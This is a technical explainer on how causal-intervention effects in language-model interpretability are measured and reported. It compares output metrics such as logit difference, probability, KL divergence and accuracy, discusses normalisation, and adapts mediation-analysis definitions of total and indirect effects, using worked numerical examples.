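# Effect measures for causal interventions on language models: why published results are hard to compare, and how to report them

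## What is measured when part of a language model is changed

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by working out its internal computation. One of its main tools is the causal intervention, in which a researcher runs a language model, overwrites part of its internal state with another value, and measures how much the output changes. The size of that change is the effect of the intervention, and researchers use it as evidence for which parts of a model matter for a behaviour.

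Two effects can have the same name and come from the same model, yet not be comparable because they measure different quantities. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, studied gender bias and reported "total effects" and "indirect effects", terms from a part of statistics that splits the effect of a treatment into the routes by which it acts. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used the same terms to find where a model recalls facts. Both groups ran experiments on GPT-2 XL, a model with about 1.5 billion parameters that OpenAI released in 2019. Vig and colleagues measured the proportional change in a ratio of two probabilities. They found a total effect of 225.22 on one set of sentences and 1.05 on another, and they warn against comparing magnitudes across their own datasets. Meng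 and colleagues measured the change in one probability. They found a total effect of 18.6%, and an indirect effect of 8.7% for a single internal state in layer 15. These two percentages can be compared with each other, but not with the 225.22 from Vig and colleagues.

"Recovery" is also ambiguous. It usually means the share of a reference change that an intervention produces. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026), a recovery of 1 means that the intervention reproduced the score of the run that supplied the activation. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) also divides by the gap between two unmodified runs, but its value of 1 does not mean a full effect.

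### From text to logits

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct represents "Colosseum" as four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The model turns each token into a vector, and a stack of layers then updates that vector. Any value the model computes along the way is called an activation.

Each layer of a transformer, the standard design for language models, has two kinds of parts. Attention heads move information from earlier token positions to the current one. The MLP, or multilayer perceptron, works on each position separately, and its individual units are neurons. Both add their output to a running total, the residual stream. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the update as

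h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + f(l),

where h(l) is the residual stream at one position after layer l, a(l) is what the attention heads add and f(l) is what the MLP adds. The addition matters for measurement. When a researcher changes one head, everything that earlier parts wrote still flows past it to the later layers, and those layers compute on the mixture.

After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. If z(i) is the logit of token i, its probability is

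p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j)),

with the sum running over the whole vocabulary. Raising one logit therefore lowers the probability of every other token. In the ratio of two probabilities, p(A)/p(B), the sum cancels, and the natural logarithm of the ratio is simply z(A) − z(B). That logarithm is the log odds of A over B. So the logit difference between two tokens and the log odds between them are the same quantity: zero when the two are equally likely, with no upper or lower limit.

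Researchers often want to know how several parts of a model work together. A circuit is a subset of the model's components and connections that is supposed to carry out a task. A component can be an attention head, an MLP layer, a neuron, or a direction in activation space.

### Three runs of the model

The basic experiment is activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run of the model with its value from a run on another input. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) explains it with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in".

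1. In the clean run, the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in". The expected answer is "Paris", and the researcher saves the activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes "The Colosseum is in", and the researcher records the output. The expected answer is now "Rome".
3. In the patched run, the model processes "The Colosseum is in" again, but the researcher overwrites one activation with the value saved from the clean run. The model computes all later layers from the altered state.

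The researcher then compares the patched run with the corrupted run. "Correct" means correct for the clean prompt, so "Paris" counts as the right answer in all three runs, even though the Colosseum is in Rome. Sometimes a single patch is enough to change the answer. When Lincroft and colleagues copy the layer-20 state at the word "Tower" into a Colosseum prompt, the prediction changes from "Rome" to "Paris". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the patched output more typically falls somewhere between the clean and corrupted outputs. The researcher then needs a number to describe the effect, since a yes or no can't capture a partial change.

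That number measures only the effect of what differs between the prompts. Both prompts are in English and both are completed with the location of a landmark, so a component that handles either can be essential to the answer and still show no effect. Heimersheim and Nanda note that patching from "Il Colosseo è dentro" into the English Colosseum prompt would instead locate where the model stores the prompt's language.

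The three runs above are an example of denoising, which puts clean activations into a corrupted run. Noising puts corrupted activations into a clean run. Ablation is meant to remove a component's contribution by setting its output to zero, to an average, or to a value from another input. Researchers use "causal tracing", "interchange intervention" and "resample ablation" as names for activation patching, but some use "causal tracing" only for denoising, or only for one particular way of corrupting the prompt.

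### The indirect object identification task

Much of the evidence about effect measures comes from one small grammatical task. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced indirect object identification (IOI) as a test case for GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. After "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". The researchers generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Since every sentence has one right name and one obvious wrong one, the difference between their logits is a natural score.

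Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 of the 144 heads. Roughly, Duplicate Token Heads detect that "John" has occurred twice, S-Inhibition Heads keep later heads from attending to the repeated name, and Name Mover Heads copy the remaining name to the output. Backup Name Mover Heads do little until a researcher knocks out the regular ones, and then take over the copying. Because of this, measuring heads one at a time can misstate how much each contributes.

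GPT-2 small's measured performance on this task depends on the score, even before any intervention. Over 100,000 sentences, Wang and colleagues found a mean logit difference of 3.56, and the right name had a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. Yet the mean probability of the right name was only 49%, because much of the remaining probability went to words that were neither name. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model on the same kind of sentence, probably because the right name there has to beat every other token.

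### Seven choices behind one number

With an intervention there is more to decide. A published effect depends on at least seven choices:

- the counterfactual: the altered prompt or replacement value
- the component that the researcher changes
- the direction, such as denoising or noising
- the output metric: the single number computed from the model's output distribution
- the effect formula, which combines the metric's values from different runs, for instance by subtracting them
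- the normalisation, if any, which divides the effect by a reference amount
- the averaging, which turns effects on many prompts into one figure

Three of the experiments above look like this when set out choice by choice:

| Choice | Vig and colleagues, neurons | Meng and colleagues | Zhang and Nanda, IOI with swapped names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | A gendered word for a profession, such as "man" for "nurse" | Random noise added to the vectors of the subject's tokens | The other name in place of the repeated one |
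| Component | One neuron or a set of neurons | The state at one layer and token | One head's output at all positions |
| Direction | From the edited prompt into the original | Clean into corrupted | Clean into corrupted |
| Output metric | Ratio of two probabilities | Probability of the correct answer | Logit difference, among others |
| Effect formula | Proportional change | Difference | Difference |
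| Normalisation | None beyond the proportional change | None | For logit difference, the gap between clean and corrupted runs |
| Averaging | Over sentences from 17 templates and 169 professions | Over 1,000 factual statements | Over 500 prompts |

Papers that look similar in such a table can still differ within a single cell. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, report a "causal indirect effect" which, like Meng and colleagues' measure, is a difference in the probability of the expected answer. But they patch in a head's mean activation over many clean runs, whereas Meng and colleagues restore the value from the same prompt. They also average within each of 21 datasets before averaging across them. Normalisation hides similar differences. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) divides an average effect by the average gain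 from a much larger patch, which replaces the final token's state after every remaining layer. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* divides for each prompt and then averages the ratios.

The field has lacked a settled convention from early on. Zhang and Nanda found "little consensus" on method in 2023. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared seven earlier studies on six features of their interventions, including the type of replacement value and the token positions changed. No two studies matched on all six, and these features did not include the choice of output metric. In November 2026, *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* still listed the replacement value, the metric and the reference distribution as choices that researchers often leave implicit.

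Differences in method can change a study's conclusions. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) showed this on the IOI task in GPT-2 small by crossing seven analytic choices, which overlap only partly with the seven above. Every setting came from a published implementation. Mahale used each combination to find a circuit, then turned the circuit into a short statement about which layers produce the behaviour and how spread out they are. Among the 7,561 combinations that produced a statement, two picked at random disagreed 73% of the time. The most common statement placed the behaviour in early layers, and the second most common placed it in late layers. Fixing the output metric reduced disagreement more than fixing any other choice, but 59% of pairs still disagreed.

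These results come from one task on one old, small model. The exact share attributed to the metric is also uncertain, because Mahale's selection rule discarded about half of all combinations, keeping nearly all that used one metric but only about a fifth of those that used another. The circuits were more stable than random ones of the same size, so they do carry information. Still, reasonable analysts using the same model and software can evidently reach opposite conclusions.

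### When two results estimate the same thing

What is missing is what statisticians call an estimand, the exact quantity that a researcher sets out to estimate. It is distinct from the procedure used to estimate it and from the resulting figure. Researchers now routinely state the estimand in drug trials. *The Estimand Framework and Causal Inference* (2024) lists the five parts to specify under an industry guideline: the population, the treatments, the endpoint, the summary measure and the intercurrent events. Intercurrent events happen after treatment starts and affect how to interpret the outcome, such as a patient switching drugs.

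A patching experiment corresponds fairly closely to a clinical trial. The prompts are the population, and the output metric is the endpoint. The counterfactual, component and direction define the treatment. The effect formula, normalisation and averaging make up the summary measure. Intercurrent events correspond less closely, though a backup head taking over after an ablation is somewhat like a patient taking another medicine.

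Two published effects are comparable only if they estimate the same quantity or a known conversion links them. If a paper divides an average effect by an average total and reports that total, readers can multiply the published ratio by it to recover the average effect. Other conversions are impossible from the published figures. For example, Meng and colleagues' 8.7% is an average change in the probability of one answer, so readers can't use it to calculate the ratio between two answers that Vig and colleagues used.

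Two studies can also report different quantities under the same name and with the same metric. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that noising and denoising the same component estimate different quantities, because the rest of the model is in a different state each time. In GPT-2 medium, the attention-head rankings from noising and denoising on the IOI task had a rank correlation of only 0.15.

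The same dependence limits what a researcher can conclude from a single well-defined result. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, ask whether a head that moves the logit difference by +0.5 would still do so after an earlier head is changed. Patching one place at a time cannot settle this in general. They tested one connection in the IOI circuit by changing both heads and found that the later head's effect barely changed, but this does not show that the same holds for other connections.

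A small example makes the remaining choices easier to see. Take a model with only two possible answers, one right and one wrong for the clean prompt. The log odds of right over wrong are:

| Run | Log odds of right over wrong |
|---|---|
| Clean | +4 |
| Corrupted | −4 |
| Patched: the corrupted prompt, with one component at its clean value | −2 |

The patch raises the log odds by 2, while switching the whole prompt raises them by 8, and the patched model still favours the wrong answer. Because there are only two possible answers, the log odds determine the entire output distribution. The counterfactual, the component and the direction are fixed, and there is only one pair of prompts, so nothing is averaged. But the component's reported effect still depends on the output metric, the formula and the normalisation.

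## The output scale: probability, logits, divergence and accuracy

A language model's output is a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and an output metric reduces these probabilities to one number. Seven metrics recur in patching experiments. In the formulas below, r is the right answer for the clean prompt and w is a chosen wrong answer, usually the one that is right for the corrupted prompt. z is a logit, p is a probability, and logarithms are natural.

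| Metric | Formula | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | p(r) | Which other tokens gain or lose |
| Log probability | ln p(r) | Which other tokens gain or lose, and most changes once p(r) is near 1 |
| Single logit | z(r) | Every other logit, and so whether r became more likely at all |
| Logit difference | z(r) − z(w) | Every token except r and w |
| KL divergence from the clean run | Σ p_clean(t) ln[p_clean(t) / p(t)], over all tokens t | Whether a change helps or hurts the right answer |
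| Top-answer accuracy | 1 if r is the most probable token, otherwise 0 | How close the top answers were |
| Interchange intervention accuracy | 1 if the patched run's top answer is the one the patch should produce, otherwise 0 | How close the top answers were |

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the two are identical, and it grows when a run gives little probability to tokens that the clean run favoured. Zhang and Nanda define the effect of a patch as how much it reduces the corrupted run's KL divergence from the clean run.

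Researchers average ordinary accuracy and interchange accuracy over many prompts. The two scores are the same in denoising, where a patch from the clean run should produce the clean prompt's answer. They differ in noising, where a successful patch should produce the corrupted prompt's answer, so ordinary accuracy falls as interchange accuracy rises. If the patched model gives a third answer instead, ordinary accuracy still falls but interchange accuracy doesn't rise.

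### One patch on every scale

In the two-answer example from the previous section, the log odds of right over wrong are +4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and −2 after the patch. With only two possible answers, log odds of d correspond to a probability of

p(r) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)).

This gives 0.982 for the clean run, 0.018 for the corrupted run and 0.119 for the patched run. The other metrics follow from these numbers. The last column gives the patch's effect as a fraction of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs.

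| Metric | Clean | Corrupted | Patched | Effect | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | +4 | −4 | −2 | 2 | 2 / 8 = 25% |
| Probability | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.119 | 0.101 | 0.101 / 0.964 = 10.5% |
| Log probability | −0.018 | −4.018 | −2.127 | 1.891 | 1.891 / 4 = 47% |
| KL divergence | 0 | 3.856 | 2.001 | 1.855 | 1.855 / 3.856 = 48% |
| Accuracy (either kind) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

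The two KL values come from summing over both answers:

- corrupted run: 0.982 × ln(0.982/0.018) + 0.018 × ln(0.018/0.982) = 3.928 − 0.072 = 3.856
- patched run: 0.982 × ln(0.982/0.119) + 0.018 × ln(0.018/0.881) = 2.071 − 0.070 = 2.001

So one patch recovers anywhere from nothing to almost half of the behaviour, and every figure is arithmetically correct.

The single logit is missing from the table because the log odds don't determine it. Suppose the right and wrong answers have logits of +2 and −2 in the clean run, and −2 and +2 in the corrupted run. A patch that raises the right answer's logit by 2 brings the log odds to −2 and recovers 50% of that logit's gap of 4. A patch that lowers the wrong answer's logit by 2 gives the same log odds and the same probabilities, but recovers 0% of the gap in the right answer's logit.

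Heimersheim and Nanda call the single logit somewhat unprincipled because adding 1 to every logit changes the metric but doesn't change the output probabilities. They add that it tends to work in practice, especially if the software first shifts the logits to have a mean of zero. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) uses a single logit in its "normalized recovery", which is the change in the correct token's logit after a patch, divided by the gap in that logit between a correct and an incorrect run. A reader could easily mistake this for the recovery of a logit difference.

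### Equal pushes, unequal scores

The scales disagree mainly because they bend in different places. Imagine four components, each of which adds 2 to the log odds whatever the others do. Patching them in one after another takes the model from the corrupted run to the clean run in four equal steps. These are the shares of the total that each step earns:

| Step in log odds | Logit difference | Probability | Log probability | KL divergence | Accuracy |
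|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 to −2 | 25% | 10.5% | 47.3% | 48.1% | 0% |
| −2 to 0 | 25% | 39.5% | 35.8% | 36.2% | 0% (a tie) |
| 0 to +2 | 25% | 39.5% | 14.2% | 13.8% | 100% |
| +2 to +4 | 25% | 10.5% | 2.7% | 1.9% | 0% |

The order of patching is arbitrary, but it affects which component looks important on every scale except the logit difference. The component patched third accounts for the whole change in accuracy, while the one patched first appears to have the largest effect on log probability and KL divergence.

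If a researcher patches one component at a time into the same corrupted run, all four start from log odds of −4 and get equal scores. Two distortions remain. First, scores are not proportional to strength. A component that adds 4 to the log odds would recover 50% in probability, nearly five times the 10.5% recovered by a component half as strong. Second, a component's score depends on the starting point. Restoring one of the four in the corrupted run recovers 47% in log probability, while removing it from the clean run loses 2.7%.

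Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where the logit starts. In the two-answer model, a step from −6 to −4 adds 1.6 points and a step from −1 to +1 adds 46. They also plot several metrics for one patching experiment on GPT-2 medium with the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of". Around layer 17, a modest rise in the logit difference corresponds to a jump in probability. In later layers, the probability and the log probability flatten out, although the logit difference can still change. The rank of the right answer jumps around layer 15 and does not otherwise change.

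Log probability is sensitive to changes near 0, where probability is not, but like probability it barely moves near 1. *Forbidden Facts* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an answer that goes from 99% to 99.9999%. Its probability rises by less than one percentage point and its log probability by only 0.01 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), but the token's logit has to rise by about 9.2 if all other logits stay the same. The change makes little difference to someone who reads a single answer, but in a million sampled answers it reduces the expected number of wrong ones from about 10,000 to one.

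They use the log odds of one token against all the others together, ln[p/(1 − p)], and prove that this follows the logit exactly. If S is the sum of exp(z(j)) over all the other tokens, then

p(i) / (1 − p(i)) = exp(z(i)) / S.

Adding c to z(i) multiplies the right side by exp(c), so the log odds rise by c. In a model with two answers, the log odds equal the logit difference. With a full vocabulary the two differ, and the log odds against all other tokens have the advantage of not requiring a choice of wrong answer.

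Because probability is a nonlinear function of log odds, readers also cannot convert a published average from one scale to the other. For example, two prompts with log odds of +8 and 0 have mean log odds of +4, which corresponds to a probability of 98%, but their mean probability is 75%.

### What the scale changed in experiments

In 2023, Zhang and Nanda tested whether the choice of metric changes where an effect seems to be. They gave GPT-2 XL 145 pairs of factual prompts and patched MLP outputs at every token position, five adjacent layers at a time. They then divided the summed effect at the subject's last token by the summed effect at the subject's middle tokens.

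| How they corrupted the prompt | Ratio in probability | Ratio in logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping in another subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Adding random noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

Meng and colleagues proposed a special role for the last subject token based on effects measured in probability. On this evidence, that role is much weaker in logit difference. With noise, the ratio is below 1, which means that the middle tokens have the larger effect. The pattern held for other window sizes and for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. It is consistent with probability exaggerating strong effects relative to weak ones, but the experiment does not isolate that cause.

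Zhang and Nanda's other experiment used the IOI task in GPT-2 small, which has two Negative Name Mover Heads that lower the score for the right name. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean over all heads. They detected both negative heads with logit difference and with KL divergence, but with probability they missed head 11.10 (layer 11, head 10, both numbered from zero).

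Probability missed head 11.10 because the right name had an average probability of only 0.03 in the corrupted run, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. The mean effect was 0.003 with a standard deviation of 0.015, which put the detection threshold, two standard deviations below the mean, at −0.027. Patching head 11.10 would have had to remove nearly all of the right name's probability to reach that threshold, and its effect was −0.022. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the right name's probability fell to 0.0005. Probability then detected neither negative head, while logit difference could still detect them.

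These results are from old, small models, but probability has the same floor in any model. Otherwise the metrics agreed quite well in this experiment. With swapped names, Zhang and Nanda found as many heads with probability as with logit difference in each of the other four classes they looked for.

Accuracy can miss effects of any sign. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, patched a single direction in the activations of one MLP layer, again on the IOI task, to make GPT-2 small prefer the wrong name. Their main score is the fractional logit difference decrease:

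FLDD = 1 − (logit difference after the patch) / (logit difference before it).

The patch scored 46.7% on this measure, but its interchange accuracy was 4.2%. Makelov and colleagues prefer the fractional score because circuits often have several components that contribute to the same signal. One component that consistently removes half of the log odds is important even if it never changes the top answer on its own, and three like it would change the answer reliably. (They go on to argue that this particular direction is misleading as an explanation, for reasons that have nothing to do with the output scale.)

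The fractional score (FLDD) divides by the logit difference of the unpatched run alone, so it differs from the share of the gap in the tables above. A score of 100% means that the two answers are tied, and a complete switch to an equally confident opposite answer scores 200%. In the running example, the corrupted run favours its own answer by 4 and the patched run by 2. The patch therefore has an FLDD of 50% but closes only 25% of the gap, even though both figures are percentages of a logit difference.

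Some recent experiments found that the choice of metric hardly mattered. *Weight Patching* (2026) compares KL divergence with a score based on the similarity of internal vectors. On an instruction-following task, the two produced nearly identical maps of the important heads and neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, though the comparison covers only that task and relies on visual inspection. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, studied how Gemma 3 27B states its confidence in an answer. They disrupted the answer's representation and then restored the state at single token positions. They measured the change in stated confidence, the change in a logit difference, and how often the first output token changed. All three metrics recovered substantially at the same two positions but not at a control position. Heimersheim and Nanda would expect such agreement when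 a result is clear-cut. They think the metric matters most in exploratory work, where the researcher ranks many components with partial effects.

### How good is the case for logit difference?

Heimersheim and Nanda trust logit difference most when metrics disagree, mainly because it matches how a transformer builds its output. Each component adds a vector to the residual stream, and this adds to the logit difference, apart from the rescaling done by layer normalisation. A component that always subtracts 1 from the logit of a repeated name therefore scores 1 on every prompt, while its score in probability depends on the rest of the model's output.

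The argument strictly holds only for what a component writes directly to the output. Kumaran and colleagues justify their use of logits by saying that the computation is linear in logit space until the final softmax. This is too strong, because the layers between a patch and the output are not linear. Even direct contributions don't add up perfectly. *Forbidden Facts* examines how Llama-2 models suppress a correct answer that the prompt forbids. It patches only what each component writes to the final position, leaves all other components alone, and compares the joint effect of many patches with the sum of their individual effects in log odds. The sum was smaller than the joint effect, though close to it for small numbers of components, particularly in the larger models.

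The other argument for the logit difference is that it controls for heads that may raise the logits of all names equally. Such a head affects the probability of "Mary", but its effect cancels out of the difference between "Mary" and "John". This is useful for studying how the model chooses between the names, but a drawback for studying how it predicts that a name should come next.

Logit difference also has weaknesses. It can rise even when the right answer has become no more likely. The corrupted run usually gives the wrong answer a high probability, so a patch that only damages the model will lower that probability and appear to help. Suppose a patch makes all 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary equally likely. If the logit difference was −4 in the corrupted run and +4 in the clean run, it is now 0, so the patch has recovered 50% of the gap even though the right answer has a probability of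 only 0.002%.

Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise researchers to check the two answers separately. A score that compares two fixed answers can't measure damage that shows only in longer text. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) steered a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model towards long-term choices by adding a vector to its activations. At the best setting, the log odds of the long-term option rose by 1.22, which multiplies the odds by exp(1.22), or about 3.4. When the steering was somewhat stronger, the quality of the model's text declined.

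The result also depends on the choice of wrong answer. With more than two options, researchers have to pick one or combine several. Kumaran and colleagues subtract the mean logit of all the other confidence classes from the logit of the class that the model originally chose. To see how much this matters, take a chosen class with a logit of 5, one strong rival at 4, and eight weak alternatives at −4:

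| Compared with | Margin | Margin after all eight weak alternatives rise by 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The strongest rival | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| The mean of all nine | 8.1 | 6.3 |
| All nine together, as log odds | 1.0 | 1.0 |

An intervention that raises only the logits of unlikely classes lowers the mean-based margin by 1.8, even though the model's behaviour is almost unchanged. This happens because the mean gives every alternative equal weight, however improbable.

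Finally, logit difference doesn't show how much probability the two answers hold together. Two answers with probabilities of 75% and 25% have the same logit difference, 1.1, as two answers with 3% and 1%. *Test, then Route* (2026), a study of how models follow if-then rules in a prompt, counts a patch as flipping the answer from one label to the other only if the two labels together still hold at least 30% of the probability. This threshold keeps patches that severely disrupt the output from counting as successes. The study also reports a graded recovery in logit difference, which has no such threshold.

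KL divergence covers the whole vocabulary, doesn't require a wrong answer for comparison, and is useful when a model rarely gets the answer right. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) uses it because the model under study passed a knowledge check on only 65 of 21,919 factual prompts, too few for a stable accuracy score. A circuit that includes the helpful heads but omits the harmful ones (negative components) can exceed the full model's logit difference, whereas KL divergence counts going past the clean run as an error. If a patch took the log odds in the running example to +6, it would recover 125% in logit difference but 99.5% in KL divergence. However, as Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Patching*, KL divergence has no direction, so it can't distinguish a change that favours the right answer from one that harms it. It also picks up changes unrelated to the task.

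### Comparing across prompts

*Beyond Patching* also makes a case for the probability difference, p(r) − p(w). It always lies between −1 and 1, and Zhang and colleagues consider it easier to compare across prompts when the two answers hold very different amounts of the total probability. A simple identity shows what is at stake. If m is the combined probability of the two answers and d is their logit difference, then

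p(r) − p(w) = m × tanh(d/2),

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The probability difference thus mixes how strongly the model prefers one answer with how likely it is to give either. The logit difference contains only the preference, because m cancels out.

Consider two prompts:

| | Combined probability of the answers | Logit difference before and after | Effect in logit difference | Effect in probability difference |
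|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 90% | −1 to +1 | 2 | 0.83 |
| Prompt B | 2% | −3 to +3 | 6 | 0.04 |

Prompt B contributes three quarters of the average logit difference, even though the model hardly ever gives either answer there. It contributes almost nothing to the average probability difference. So Zhang and colleagues have a point if the aim is to measure how much an intervention changes what the model outputs. For measuring how components shift a preference, the probability difference has the same problems of bending and a floor described above, because it is bounded. When m is 1, as in the running example, it gives the patch the same 10.5% as the probability. Reporting the logit difference together with m would let readers calculate the probability and the probability difference on each prompt.

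*Rule vs.Consequence* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion from Zhang and colleagues for its own data. The model judges whether an action is morally acceptable, and in 59% of the examples the probability of "Acceptable" is below 0.1. Shifts in probability are negligible in these examples, so the study uses log odds. Log odds make small movements visible even when they barely change the model's answers. For example, when the probability of "Acceptable" rises from 0.1% to 1%, the log odds increase by 2.3, but the model still rejects the action 99 times out of 100.

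### Sets of answers, long answers and free text

Many questions have more than one acceptable answer, so there is no single r. The usual solution is to add up probabilities. *Rule vs. Consequence* compares four tokens on each side, including "Acceptable" and "yes" on one and "Unacceptable" and "no" on the other, and takes the difference between the logarithms of the two sums, which is the log odds between the two sets of answers. Zhang and colleagues instead subtract the sums without taking logarithms on the greater-than task, in which a model completes a sentence such as "The plan lasted from the year 1760 to the year 17". Two-digit numbers above 60 are right and the rest are wrong. They do the same on two of their grammar tasks with about 1,100 pairs of singular and plural verbs. A logit difference between two single tokens can only approximate these effects.

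Averaging logits over a set is not equivalent to adding probabilities, because a mean gives improbable members as much weight as probable ones, as with the confidence classes above.

Answers of several tokens raise a different problem. Zhang and colleagues score only the first token of a long country name such as "Turkmenistan". This is cheap, but it fails if both answers begin with the same token. If a model splits numbers into digits, for instance, 40 and 45 have the same first token and the difference is always zero. Niu, Zhu and Che (2026), in *Inside VLM Chart Reading*, therefore score whole answers when they test how two models that process images read values from bar charts. They add up the log probability of each token given the tokens before it:

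S(a) = Σ ln p(a_t | prompt, a_1, …, a_(t−1)).

The difference between S for the original chart's answer and S for the altered chart's answer replaces the logit difference. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* adds the end-of-text token, so that "4" can't score well just because "45" starts with it.

To compute these sums, researchers feed the model each answer token by token, regardless of what the model would have written. This measures how likely one answer is relative to another, but not whether the model would produce either. The sums also depend on the length of the answers. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) copies activations between a model before and after preference training, and compares the log probabilities of two entire responses, one that people preferred and one that they rejected. A shift of 0.02 per token adds up to 2 over 100 tokens, as much as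 the patch's whole effect in the running example. An effect on long responses is therefore not comparable with an effect on one-word answers, even though both are differences in log probability.

When a model writes freely, researchers need a way to turn its text into a number. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) copies the final token's state, one layer at a time, from one prompt into another that calls for a different output language. It then measures the log probability of a reference text and uses an automatic language detector to measure the share of outputs in each language. The log probability falls both when the model switches language and when it stays in the right language but gets the content wrong, and the detector distinguishes these two cases.

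Sampling adds random error to measured effects, whatever the scale. To measure a model's stance on a statement, *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) draws 30 answers per prompt, each a digit d from 1 to 7, and converts them to a score between −1 and 1 with the formula (d − 4)/3. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.5, the mean of 30 would have a standard error of about 0.09, so a smaller effect on a single prompt could easily be due to chance. For one-digit answers, researchers could avoid this error by calculating the expected score from the probabilities of the seven digits, but this method doesn't work for longer texts.

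The crudest scores count surface features. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) measures the effect of a patch on coding questions by the share of output lines that contain indentation, brackets or programming keywords. It compares patching the five layers that a system prompt changes most with patching the five it changes least. A model passes the causal test if the first set shifts the share of code-like lines by at least 0.01 more than the second, in either direction. Each model gets ten questions, so if the shifts are averaged over them, a difference of little more than ten percentage points in one answer is enough to pass.

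## Total and indirect effects: one name, several formulas

The terms "total effect" and "indirect effect" come from causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable, called the mediator. Its definitions specify which runs of a model to compare, but not whether to subtract or divide their scores, and language-model papers have done both.

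### The definitions

Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, studied how epidemiologists could separate the direct effect of an exposure from the effect that an intermediate variable relays. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, gave the definitions that Vig and colleagues later adapted to language models. In one of Pearl's examples, a drug causes headaches, patients with headaches take aspirin, and the aspirin has its own effect on the disease. Suppose that patients take aspirin only if they are on the drug, and that these are the recovery rates (the numbers are invented):

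| | No aspirin | Aspirin |
|---|---|---|
| No drug | 20% | 30% |
| Drug | 50% | 70% |

Let Y(x, z) be the outcome under treatment x with the mediator set to z. Let x* be the reference treatment (here, no drug), and let Z(x) be the mediator's value under x. E is the average over patients.

- **Total effect:** E[Y(x, Z(x))] − E[Y(x*, Z(x*))]. Patients get the drug and take aspirin as they normally would, so recovery rises from 20% to 70%, or 50 points.
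- **Natural direct effect:** E[Y(x, Z(x*))] − E[Y(x*, Z(x*))]. Patients get the drug but take only as much aspirin as they would have without it. Recovery rises to 50%, or 30 points.
- **Natural indirect effect:** E[Y(x*, Z(x))] − E[Y(x*, Z(x*))]. Patients don't get the drug but take the aspirin they would have taken with it. Recovery rises to 30%, or 10 points.

The direct and indirect effects add up to 40 points, but the total effect is 50. The other 10 points come from an interaction, because they appear only when a patient has both the drug and the aspirin. Pearl shows that the two effects add up to the total in linear systems. In general, the total equals the indirect effect of starting the drug minus the direct effect of stopping it. Stopping the drug while keeping the aspirin lowers recovery from 70% to 30%, a direct effect of −40 points, so the total is 10 − (−40) = 50 points.

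In a patching experiment, the prompt is the treatment and the component is the mediator. To measure an indirect effect, the researcher runs the model on one prompt but sets the component to the value it has on the other prompt.

Separating direct from indirect effects is much easier in a language model than in patients. Robins and Greenland showed that even a randomised crossover trial, in which each patient receives both treatments in turn, can't separate them without special assumptions. Robins and Richardson (2010), in *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects*, discuss the effect smoking would have on heart attacks if its effect on blood pressure were blocked. No randomised experiment on those three variables can measure this effect without further assumptions. The problem doesn't arise in a language model, because activation patching can insert an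 activation recorded on another prompt.

The word "natural" refers to that recorded value. Mueller, Xia and Linzen (2022) explain in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* that the component takes a value it would have on a real input, not a preset constant such as zero. Usage is inconsistent here too. In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021) also set attention heads to zero and interpret the result as the "controlled indirect effect" from Pearl. But Pearl argues that only direct effects have a controlled version, because holding variables constant can't block the direct path.

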